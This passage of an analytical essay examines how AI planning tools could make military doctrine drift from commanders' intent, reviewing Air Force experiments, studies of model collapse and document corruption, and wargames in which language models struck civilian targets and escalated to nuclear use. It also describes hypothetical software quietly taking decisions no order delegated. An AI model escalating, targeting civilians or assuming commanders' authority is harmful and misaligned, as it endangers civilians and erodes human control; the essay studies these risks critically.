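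DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, moved from single weapons to whole courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and an Air Force team. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship drifting at sea. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, by Henley, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The machines were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best machine's options met that standard.

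Henley does not define "valid" or name the people who judged the plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force evaluated them. The closest thing to a definition is in the Air Force's request for proposals, which BidNet Direct reposted. In it, the Air Force asked how accurate or error-free the decisions were and said it would assess the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. A valid plan was therefore probably one without disqualifying errors, such as sending an aircraft without enough fuel to return. Checking for such errors is useful, but a plan without them can still be a poor way to achieve what the commander wants. Without the marking scheme, readers cannot tell whether the judges took that into account.

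The comparison also favored the software in several ways, most of which Ohlund pointed out himself. The problems involved space, naval and electronic warfare, but most of the participants had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Both sides had about 20 pages of briefing documents, including the commander's intent and weapon performance tables, and the people forgot or misremembered some of the material under pressure that the organizers had deliberately created. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its tool could read them. The comparison also set the best tool's 97% against 48% for people in general, and Henley gives no figures for the other tools.

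The simulation could not fully include weather, which the software had handled poorly in DASH 2, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a unit can execute. The result is still impressive because, on unfamiliar problems with a one-hour limit, a well-prepared tool made far fewer errors than the people did. It seems safe to expect that armed forces will want such tools.

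In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these steps in an experiment. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes three tools, each built by a different company. The first identified things that might need a response, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team finished five or six taskings in the time one used to take. If the first tool fails to flag an object, the other two never match it with a weapon or plan a response to it. Ohlund wants to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions", and commanders using these tools would choose from options that three companies' software had narrowed in turn.

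### Staffs that plan continuously

All of these tools fit into a process that ends when the commander approves a plan. In *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, questioned that process itself. They argued that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could replace the 200-year-old design of the modern headquarters, with its numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on. They compared several ways of organizing a staff around such agents, using scenarios from a possible war over Taiwan, and found what they called the Adaptive Staff Model the most promising.

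In an Adaptive Staff, officers and AI agents plan continuously. The agents draw on doctrine, military history and current data to revise the options as the situation changes, and the officers question and redirect the agents. The commander therefore has a changing set of options instead of a single plan that starts to become outdated as soon as it is issued. The comparison used hypothetical scenarios, so it supports trying the design more than it shows how a real headquarters would perform with it.

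Continuous revision is appealing because a plan based on yesterday's enemy positions may be worse than no plan. McDowell and colleagues also expect software to keep updating a course of action after the commander has selected it. But these updates make it harder to establish what the commander approved. Suppose a brigade commander accepts a crossing at 6 a.m. that keeps one battalion in reserve. The software proposes a small change every 20 minutes, and the staff accepts each one. By 9 a.m., after nine changes, the reserve battalion is guarding a second bridge. The commander never decided to fight without a reserve, and the staff might have trouble identifying who did. An Adaptive Staff would need a rule about which changes go back to the commander, and losing the reserve should be one of them.

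### How recommendations become standard procedure

Something similar could happen over months, across many operations. Suppose every brigade in a division uses the same planning tool, and its scoring favors speed. In most exercises the tool ranks a fast assault over two bridges first, and commanders tend to accept it because it is a reasonable plan. After a year, the engineers load their trucks for that plan, the artillery keeps a matching target list, and nobody has practiced a night crossing upstream for some time. New captains learn the two-bridge assault as the way the division crosses rivers, even though the field manual is unchanged and still describes several ways.

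This is a projection, and no published account of DASH or COA-GPT documents such a case. Units also form habits without software, but those habits usually stay within the unit until somebody writes them down and the Army authenticates them as techniques. A shared tool could spread a habit to every brigade without either step. No approving authority would review the two-bridge assault, because no one would have proposed it as a change.

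The effect would be stronger if the software learned from feedback. McDowell and colleagues envision staff officers teaching the software which features of a plan they prefer. If officers mostly see two-bridge assaults, and approve them, the software will learn to offer more of them. Its developers might take the rising approval rate as a sign that the tool was improving.

The need to coordinate could also make the top recommendation hard to refuse. The same paper includes a fictional Major Mahomes, whose communications fail under enemy jamming. The major expects the other units' software to rank the same plan highly, so he can guess what they will do without talking to them. That would be very valuable in a real battle, but an officer who departed from the recommendation, even for a good reason, would risk fighting alone. In the story, Mahomes does choose a different plan, but only as the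 software shows that word of it is reaching the other units.

Some procedures might lapse. McDowell and colleagues suggest that many current techniques involve repetition, group discussion and restating an idea in different words because these habits help people understand one another under stress. Sherman's reply to Grant was an example. A program that sends each unit a detailed plan within seconds could make such replies seem a waste of time, and subordinates might stop writing them even though the manual still recommended them. McDowell and colleagues also warn that attempts to introduce advanced technology often replace these features.

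The Air Force already has a way for software experiments to shape later practice. The squadron that hosts DASH turns the results into requirements for the software the service will buy. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) quotes a laboratory official who wants to deliver new capabilities in a "rapid and repeatable cycle". Doctrine may come later. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. If airmen have used a tool for two years before anyone writes that doctrine, the writers will probably start from what airmen already do with it.

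A practice that depends on software can also change as fast as the software. A developer might double the penalty for lost units in the next version and describe the change in the release notes as an improvement to scoring. The tool might then start ranking the night crossing first, and within a few exercises the whole division could be crossing rivers differently.

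## How repeated updates could depart from commanders' intent

No published account describes an armed force whose doctrine drifted because of AI. The argument that it could happen draws on accidents that predate language models, experiments with civilian documents, and reasoning about how the update cycle works. Some of that reasoning supports the opposite concern, that doctrine might stay the same when it ought to change.

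### Drift without AI

On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The same airborne radar plane was controlling both flights. Investigators with practically unlimited resources worked on the case for almost two years and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, concluded that the people involved had behaved much as anyone would have expected. He attributed the shootdown partly to "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

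Practical drift is hard to notice because each unit's way of working suits that unit. The written procedure matters most when units that seldom work together suddenly have to, and by then they may no longer all follow it.

A related idea from sociology is the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Cultures*, traced this process through the loss of two space shuttles. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design allowed for no erosion of the rings. When erosion appeared on the second flight, engineers studied the damage and calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and NASA kept flying. Vaughan wrote that this first acceptance "set a precedent on which future decisions were based". Reviewers later judged new damage against what earlier reviews had accepted,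 so NASA's standard shifted without anyone deciding to shift it. In January 1986 a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records Vaughan read in the National Archives showed that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. She had expected to find misconduct. The warning signs were also hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by one with none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem, and recurring damage came to look like part of normal operation.

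The loss of *Columbia* in 2003, after foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle, followed the same pattern. But the engineers who worried about the O-rings had written a series of memos, and Vaughan found no similar series about the foam. NASA had classed damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance cost before the first launch, so foam strikes never looked like a safety question. A software developer who lists a doubled penalty for lost units under "improvements to scoring" similarly makes a tactical change look harmless.

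In Snook's case, practice changed while the written procedure stayed the same. At NASA, officials approved each step, and the standard changed. The update cycle could combine these two kinds of change. If brigades get used to crossing rivers in one way, doctrine writers will find that way in most of the brigades' reports, and the next manual may make it official.

### Reports that record what is easy to measure

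Suppose a corps commander wants river crossings seized so that the enemy cannot shift its reserves to another front. In each exercise, software logs how long the crossing took, how many vehicles the brigade lost and how much ammunition it fired. It is much harder to establish whether the enemy's reserves would have stayed put, and the report includes this only if an observer thinks to write it down. When doctrine writers later ask what the successful crossings had in common, they will probably compare the fast ones. After several revisions, brigades might be very good at crossing quickly in places where a crossing does not threaten the enemy's reserves.

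Armed forces kept convenient statistics long before AI, but new tools could make those statistics more prominent. Halldale's *AI Platform Speeds Up Military Training Debriefs* reports that Thales, a French defense company, is launching a platform that turns data from live exercises into findings for after-action reviews. Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights* describes A3R, a tool from the Swedish company Saab that automates such reviews. These products could well improve the record, since a position log is more reliable than a tired officer's memory. They could also lead reports to give more space to what was logged than to what somebody had to judge.

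Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the U.S. National Defense University, add that the data systems behind a decision may also filter reports of its effects, so that staffs infer results they have not observed. For example, a system recommends a strike on an artillery battery. The battery stops firing, and the system records it as destroyed, although it has only moved. Because the strike is counted as a success, the next version of the software is more likely to recommend the same kind of strike. Annett and Giordano expect the gap between intent and outcome to widen under such conditions, but they offer no cases or data. One patrol sent to the battery's old position would correct the record, but it would take time, which the software is meant to save.

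### AI text returning as source material

AI could enter the reports at several points. In March 2025 the Center for Army Lessons Learned published *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), in which one of its staff encouraged units to use chatbots. The guidance covers both planning and operations. A unit might therefore draft its report with a chatbot before other AI tools condense it for the doctrine writers. Creed did not tell Task & Purpose how much of the material in the writers' databases AI had already summarized.

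In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) use a die to explain why a language model loses variety when developers train it on its own output. Someone who rolls a fair die ten times has about a 16% chance of never seeing a 2. If that happens and the person builds a new die to match the ten rolls, the new die can never produce a 2. Druck and Smith then tested whether something similar happens when the model stays the same and only retrieves text it wrote earlier.

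Druck and Smith collected 1,019 questions with no single right answer, such as which video games are the best of all time, along with the web pages that commercial AI systems had cited in answering them. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using those pages. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles, added these to the sources and asked again, for up to 30 rounds. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when they added no articles by the model.

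In one set of simulations, Druck and Smith replaced just one source with a model-written article, and by the next round the answers to 22.8% of the questions comparing products, people or places had become uniform. Replacing every source raised the figure only to 28.7%. The models also cited their own articles more often than expected from those articles' share of the sources, even after controlling for quality. In the most realistic setup, the articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, and about three-quarters of the simulations still ended in uniform answers.

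Chance partly determined which answer survived. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists. The game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers to the video game question and in none of the last answers. Two Army centers could similarly start from the same reports on protecting command posts and settle on different lessons, and the sources within each center would appear to agree.

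This effect should develop more slowly in the military. Druck and Smith added no new human writing during their simulations, but the Army receives new reports every week. Doctrine writers also show drafts to experts, who may remember the missing options. How much new human reporting would prevent the effect is an open question, and the answer probably depends on whether the search tool can distinguish first-hand observations from summaries.

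Ordinary accuracy tests might not detect the problem. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) searched a pool of documents, 67% of which were AI-generated. More than 80% of the material retrieved was AI-generated, but the accuracy of the answers stayed stable. A doctrine office that tested its tool with factual questions could get good scores while the evidence behind the answers became steadily less independent.

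Repeated processing can also change the meaning of a text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortions accumulated when texts passed through chains of AI translation, with each output used as the next input. Stricter instructions and controlling the temperature setting reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

### Comparing each draft with the last version

Suppose a manual originally contains the instruction "Keep a reserve until the commander decides to commit it." Brigades in several exercises are short of troops, so the writers change this to "Normally keep a reserve" in the next version. A later writer changes it to "Keep a reserve when forces permit", and an AI tool asked for plainer language turns that into "Consider keeping a reserve." Each reviewer sees a change of a few words and a plausible reason for it. Nobody has decided that brigades should routinely fight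 without a reserve, but a new captain could reasonably read the manual that way.

A reviewer with the original sentence and the reason for it would be much more likely to see the problem. A reference statement is a fixed, dated record of intent for comparison with later versions. In this example, it might record that brigades keep a reserve so that the commander can respond to the unexpected. The reviewer could then ask whether a brigade following the latest version could still respond to the unexpected.

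An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how much reviewers can miss when they compare a document only with its previous version. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Each model had to make a substantial change to a document, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then reverse it in a new session, so a perfect editor would reproduce the original. After ten of these round trips, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content.

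For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the average similarity to the original fell from 94.3% after the first round trip to 71.5% after the tenth. It was 72.1% after the ninth, so a reviewer who compared the last version only with the one before it would typically have found a further loss of 0.6 points and might have concluded that the document was still sound.

A short trial did not reliably show how a model would do over a long series of edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files and running code, and those models lost an average of six more points than they did without the tools.

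The loss in a real manual should be much smaller. In the study, no one checked the documents between edits, whereas Army writers review every line, and the edits were more drastic than most changes to doctrine. Newer models have also since surpassed those tested. Most of the 19 models handled Python code almost perfectly but did worse on ordinary prose, which makes up most of a manual. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so a reviewer would be looking for a few serious mistakes in an otherwise sound text.

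### Authority delegated in small steps

Authority can shift from commanders to software without any change to a manual. Suppose a division adopts software that suggests the order of ammunition deliveries, and a logistics officer approves each suggestion. After two months without a bad one, the officer starts approving them in batches. The division then lets the software reorder deliveries on its own, first within a battalion and later between brigades. One day the software sends most of the artillery shells to the northern brigade because that brigade is firing more, which leaves the southern brigade unable to attack. The software has in effect chosen which brigade makes the main effort, a decision that belongs to the commander and that no order delegated.

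In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case, in which AI agents reorder priorities across several levels of command as a battle develops. They argue that decision rights pass to the system without anyone deliberately transferring them. They also point out that drift is hard to detect, because the system may produce the same new list of priorities whether it is responding properly to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs a record of why the list changed.

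In another of their scenarios, an AI system maintains the picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next and passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from what sensors observed. The first watch might see no vehicles on a bridge, the system might infer that the bridge is damaged, and officers on the third watch might plan around a damaged bridge that nobody has inspected. Because the software version has not changed, the usual rules would not require a new test. Both scenarios are illustrations, so they show where existing tests could fail but not how often the problem has occurred in an armed force.

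Commanders may also have difficulty seeing what they have delegated. Annett and Giordano argue that as software takes over more of the ranking and filtering, human influence moves from the decision to the design and authorization of the system. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that political and ethical choices can become part of a system's design, where commanders do not see them. COA-GPT's subtraction of ten points for each lost unit was a small example of such a choice, which a commander could reverse only after learning that it had been made.

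### A simple model of the gap

A little arithmetic shows why small departures need not stay small. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let g(t) be the gap between practice and commanders' intent after t updates. Each update pushes practice away from intent by an amount b, and each review removes a share r of the gap that already exists. Then:

g(t+1) = (1 − r)g(t) + b

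Suppose the gap starts at 0, b is 2 and r is 0.25. The first update makes the gap 2. The next review removes a quarter of that, leaving 1.5, and the second update raises it to 3.5. After the third update it is about 4.6. The gap grows more slowly each time as it approaches b divided by r, which is 8. At that size, review removes as much as each update adds.

Without a reference statement, reviewers have nothing to measure the accumulated gap against, so r is 0. The gap then grows by 2 with each update and reaches 24 after 12. Careful line-by-line checking could still help by making each push smaller. If it cut b to 0.5, the gap would take 48 updates to reach 24, but it would still grow without limit.

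Now suppose the armed force doubles its updates from 12 to 24 a year without adding reviewers. If each review gets half the effort and removes half as large a share, r falls to 0.125 and the limit doubles to 16.

| Case | Updates a year | b | r | Gap after one year | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review against a reference statement | 12 | 2 | 0.25 | 7.7 | 8 |
| No reference statement | 12 | 2 | 0 | 24 | None |
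| Twice the updates, same yearly review effort | 24 | 2 | 0.125 | 15.4 | 16 |
| Twice the updates, each half as large | 24 | 1 | 0.125 | 7.7 | 8 |

The last case shows that frequent updating is not harmful in itself. If an armed force makes the same changes in smaller pieces, b halves along with r and the limit stays at 8. The danger comes from making more changes with the same number of reviewers. AI might also make reviewing take less work, which would keep r from falling.

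In the model, every push goes in the same direction. If the directions were random, many pushes would cancel out, and 12 without review would typically leave a gap of about 7 instead of 24. A consistent direction seems likely where the reports always reward the same thing, such as speed, and less likely where the errors are of many kinds.

It also assumes that b stays constant. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the last, so extrapolating in a straight line from the early losses would have greatly overstated the later ones. The push might instead grow as more AI-written summaries enter the document store. The share that review removes could change too. Reviewers may spot a big gap more easily than a small one, which would raise r, but NASA's reviewers became used to the damage they kept seeing, which would lower it. Halving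 the review effort would not necessarily halve r, because reviewers with less time might drop only their least useful checks.

Describing the gap with a single number is crude, since a manual can be right about reserves and wrong about command posts. The model cannot predict how far any army's doctrine will drift without measurements of b and r from a real doctrine office. Its most serious limitations are that it assumes updates only do harm and that commanders' intent and the battlefield never change.

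### Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement

A retired Indian naval commander expects AI to cause nearly the opposite problem. Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, argues that AI makes doctrine harden when it should change. He describes a loop with five stages:

1. **Doctrine input.** Planners build assumptions into the system, such as that an adversary's past behavior predicts what it will do next. The system treats them as settled facts.
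2. **AI training.** Developers train the system on historical data that reflects the same assumptions, so its output seems to confirm them.
3. **Filtered output.** The system does generate unlikely but serious scenarios. It gives them low confidence scores, and they end up in annexes or drop out of briefings.
4. **Reinforcement.** Commanders short of time accept results that agree with doctrine, because only a departure from doctrine needs justifying. Each acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.
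5. **Attention-gating failure.** The system ranks its output by confidence, relevance and agreement with what the user wants, so the unusual scenarios never reach the person deciding.

The third and fifth stages overlap, and Srivatsan acknowledges that the stages run together in practice. He thinks sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, makes the whole loop worse. He also argues that if after-action reports emphasize "success metrics", the AI learns to produce more targets instead of better strategic results, and doctrine becomes less adaptable.

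Srivatsan's evidence comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. He cites a strike on a school in Minab, which he attributes to outdated imagery, and a rate of about 42 suggested targets an hour, which he believes left people no time for real review. His other two cases concern prediction. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked gas facilities in the Gulf, although its behavior from 2015 to 2024 had suggested it would rely on proxy forces. According to Srivatsan, AI tools rated such escalation improbable, and the plans were based on the conflict staying contained.

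These cases fall well short of validating the hypothesis, though he says they do. He fitted the explanation to events whose outcome he already knew, and all four come from one war. He had no access to the systems, and his endnotes are mainly press reports, commentary and general works on AI. For the claim that AI gave the closure of Hormuz a low probability, he cites articles on the disruption to oil and gas, on Israeli targeting in Gaza and on AI bias in general. None of these is a record of what the planning software predicted. Planners could have misjudged Iran without AI, as general staffs have often misjudged their enemies.

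One unexpected event does not prove that the software rated it wrongly, because an event that a well-calibrated system rates at 5% should still happen about one time in 20. Testing whether the software is at fault would require the full list of scenarios from several operations, with their scores and a record of which ones reached the commander, as well as a comparison with similar staffs planning without the software. If those staffs dropped unusual scenarios just as often, the cause would be the doctrine or the habits of command, and changing the software would do little.

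The hypothesis is still plausible enough to deserve that test. In simulations by Druck and Smith, the models' answers became uniform and also moved away from where they started, which suggests that drift and hardening can occur together. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that officers who rely on the same models will lose the variety of views they need to recognize a surprise. A division could drift into always making the two-bridge assault and then keep making it after the enemy has learned to wait at both bridges.

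A reference statement would do little to reveal hardening, because a manual that never changes will still match its old reference statement. To see that the manual has become outdated, reviewers need evidence from outside the update cycle, such as what the enemy is now doing.

### Slow revision and changing circumstances

Updating doctrine more slowly would not guarantee that it stays close to commanders' intent. Suppose commanders want a headquarters to survive and keep directing the battle, and the manual's instructions are to set up its tents, generators and antennas in one place. If the enemy then acquires cheap drones, a unit that follows the unchanged manual is likely to lose its headquarters.

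In the model, changing circumstances add to the gap every month, even if nobody updates the manual. If they added 1 a month, a manual left unrevised for five years would have a gap of 60, far more than the limit of 16 under hurried updating. These numbers are also invented, and a quiet five years might add almost nothing. But in a war where equipment changes every few months, an old procedure could easily be further from what commanders want than a hastily revised one.

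*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) proposes a language model for strategic planning that developers would retrain every quarter, and contrasts this with doctrine cycles of five to seven years. The retraining would draw on comments from senior strategists and on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are a weak point because an officer can say at once whether an answer seems good, but may not learn for months, if ever, whether the plan would have worked. Quarterly retraining on such ratings could spread officers' existing opinions faster than it spreads new information from the battlefield.

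Whether an update departs from commanders' intent depends largely on what it responds to. When reports show drones finding large command posts, a quick change to smaller, more scattered ones brings the manual closer to what commanders want. Reviewers can recognize this only if the reference statement records the purpose, which is to keep the headquarters alive and able to command. If the statement instead specified equipment such as tents and generators, reviewers would mistake a necessary adaptation for drift. If commanders later decide that some headquarters are expendable, they have to issue a new, dated statement, or reviewers will keep holding updates to a purpose the commanders have abandoned.

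## What simulation studies have found

No published study appears to have simulated several rounds of AI-assisted revision of military doctrine. Researchers have simulated smaller parts of the update cycle, such as how much authority an operator gives software during an hour of planning, or which actions language models select as a crisis continues. Others have tested whether AI agents keep to a goal over many steps. In several of these studies, the researchers' choice of equations or available actions largely determined the result.

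### Trust and authority during one hour

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated an operator and an AI tool planning a cyberattack on an enemy's air defenses. The attack would shut down the network in a coastal city for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut hospitals' data links and the systems that control shipping. The operator and the tool had an hour to assess proportionality, the legal requirement to weigh expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage.

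The simulation is a set of equations in which six quantities raise or lower one another over time, a technique called system dynamics. No people or AI models took part.

| Quantity | Starting value | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's expertise | 0.50 | Feedback from the AI | Mental workload |
| AI competence | 0.40 | Feedback from the operator | Uncertainty |
| Shared awareness of the situation | 0.25 | Updates between the two | Gaps in what each has observed |
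| Operator's trust in the AI | 0.40 | Good AI performance | Poorly justified recommendations |
| AI authority | 0.20 | Trust and shared awareness | Uncertainty |
| Operator's workload | 0.30 | Incoming tasks | Handing work to the AI |

The quantities form five feedback loops, two of which are self-reinforcing. Better explanations speed up learning, and an AI that exceeds expectations gains authority and data, which may improve it further. The other three loops are restraining. Rising uncertainty lowers the AI's authority, rising authority brings more supervision and review, and a workload above a safety threshold automatically cuts authority and slows the flow of tasks.

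For the first 30 minutes, expertise and competence rose, the AI's authority grew gradually, and the proportionality score stayed slightly positive. Then trust collapsed, and authority and military advantage fell sharply while expected civilian harm stayed high. The score was positive for only 44% of the simulated hour, so the planners would have had to delay, change or cancel the attack. Maathuis and Cools attribute this fragility to high uncertainty, which they set at 0.35. They say trust fell faster than the oversight loop, which works gradually, could reduce the AI's authority.

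Much of this follows from the choice of equations. The model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has. Withdrawing authority therefore makes the attack look less worthwhile, even though the air defenses matter as much as before. If the equations had let a human planner take over the work without losing the advantage, the score might not have fallen.

The equation for authority also leaves the sudden withdrawal partly unexplained:

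change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start this comes to 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18, so authority rises. With uncertainty at 0.35, authority can fall only if the first two terms together drop below 0.0875. For that to happen with shared awareness at its low starting value, trust would have to fall below zero. Either awareness also fell below its starting value, or the automatic safety rules, which Maathuis and Cools describe only in words, helped lower authority. The printed equation for workload also conflicts with the text, because it makes workload grow faster as the AI gains authority, while the text describes delegation as relieving the operator.

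Maathuis and Cools do not give the number of runs or the formula for the proportionality score. They also report only one level of uncertainty, so the simulation cannot show that uncertainty caused the collapse. It models the point in the update cycle where someone delegates part of a decision, and does not include the revision of a manual. Its most useful suggestion is that a rule for taking authority back from software also needs testing, because an abrupt withdrawal could return the work to the operator at the worst moment.

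### Military actions chosen turn by turn

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated air conflicts using the language models GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini-2.5 (Google) and LLaMA-3.1 (Meta). Each simulation involved six fictional countries, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to airstrikes. The next turn began with an AI-written summary of the results. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 per model, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

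Two of Drinkall's measures concern the law. One counts strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, which would break the legal rule that forces must distinguish civilian from military targets. The other counts strikes on dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which may be lawful depending on the circumstances. To measure harm, he used three past attacks to assign each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The U.S. military has used similar estimates to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

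All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. LLaMA did so in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth, with averages of 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation. These are small shares of the 252 actions that six countries could take in 14 turns, and picking actions at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. But even one strike on a hospital would be grave if an officer approved it. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, which averaged between 15 and 17 per simulation.

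The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. The table shows the average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target.

| Model | Turns 1–4 | Turns 5–9 | Turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 37.4 |
| All three | 16.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

This could be a kind of drift or a response to a worsening war. Because all six countries ran on the same model, one country's aggressive move gave five copies of that model a reason to retaliate. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether officers would have moved in the same direction. He also notes that half of the available actions involved physical force, which may have encouraged aggression.

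The simulation represents the part of the update cycle in which reports of one decision shape the next. It does not represent revisions to a manual, because the models' instructions stayed the same throughout. It suggests that testing a planning tool only on the opening moves of a conflict could underestimate the harm the tool would recommend later.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Drinkall adapted his method from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for fictional nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed significant escalation at first, although peaceful actions outnumbered violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United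 States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write only that models can be more aggressive. Both papers agree that changing the scenario changed the models' answers. The results of the 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

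In Payne's own experiment, the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

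In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Players reached it three times, twice because the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the nuclear option it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario included a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. In one game it acted with relative restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the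 scenario. Still, the result supports the warning in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. A staff that tested a planning tool in exercises without deadlines could get quite different recommendations in a battle with one, even if neither the model nor the manual had changed.

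Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models but very little about how people behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public to deter adversaries, while officials discuss their doubts in private. If Panda and Reddie are right, a model trained on published nuclear doctrine may have learned the public posture without the private doubts. Their criticism is fair, but it matters less for planning software, because an armed force needs to know how the model itself behaves.

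Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of running games. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and the framing, and put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The study does not follow behavior over time, but it shows why a test of drift has to repeat its runs, since answers given a month apart may differ no more than answers given on the same afternoon.

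Small changes in instructions can also have large effects. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of an escalating conflict and had them decide only the tenth, so that only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. These experiments simulate the step where software turns instructions into recommendations. Developers who paste a revised manual into a planning tool's instructions could therefore change its advice through the manual's tone as well as its content.

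### Agents that take over another agent's work

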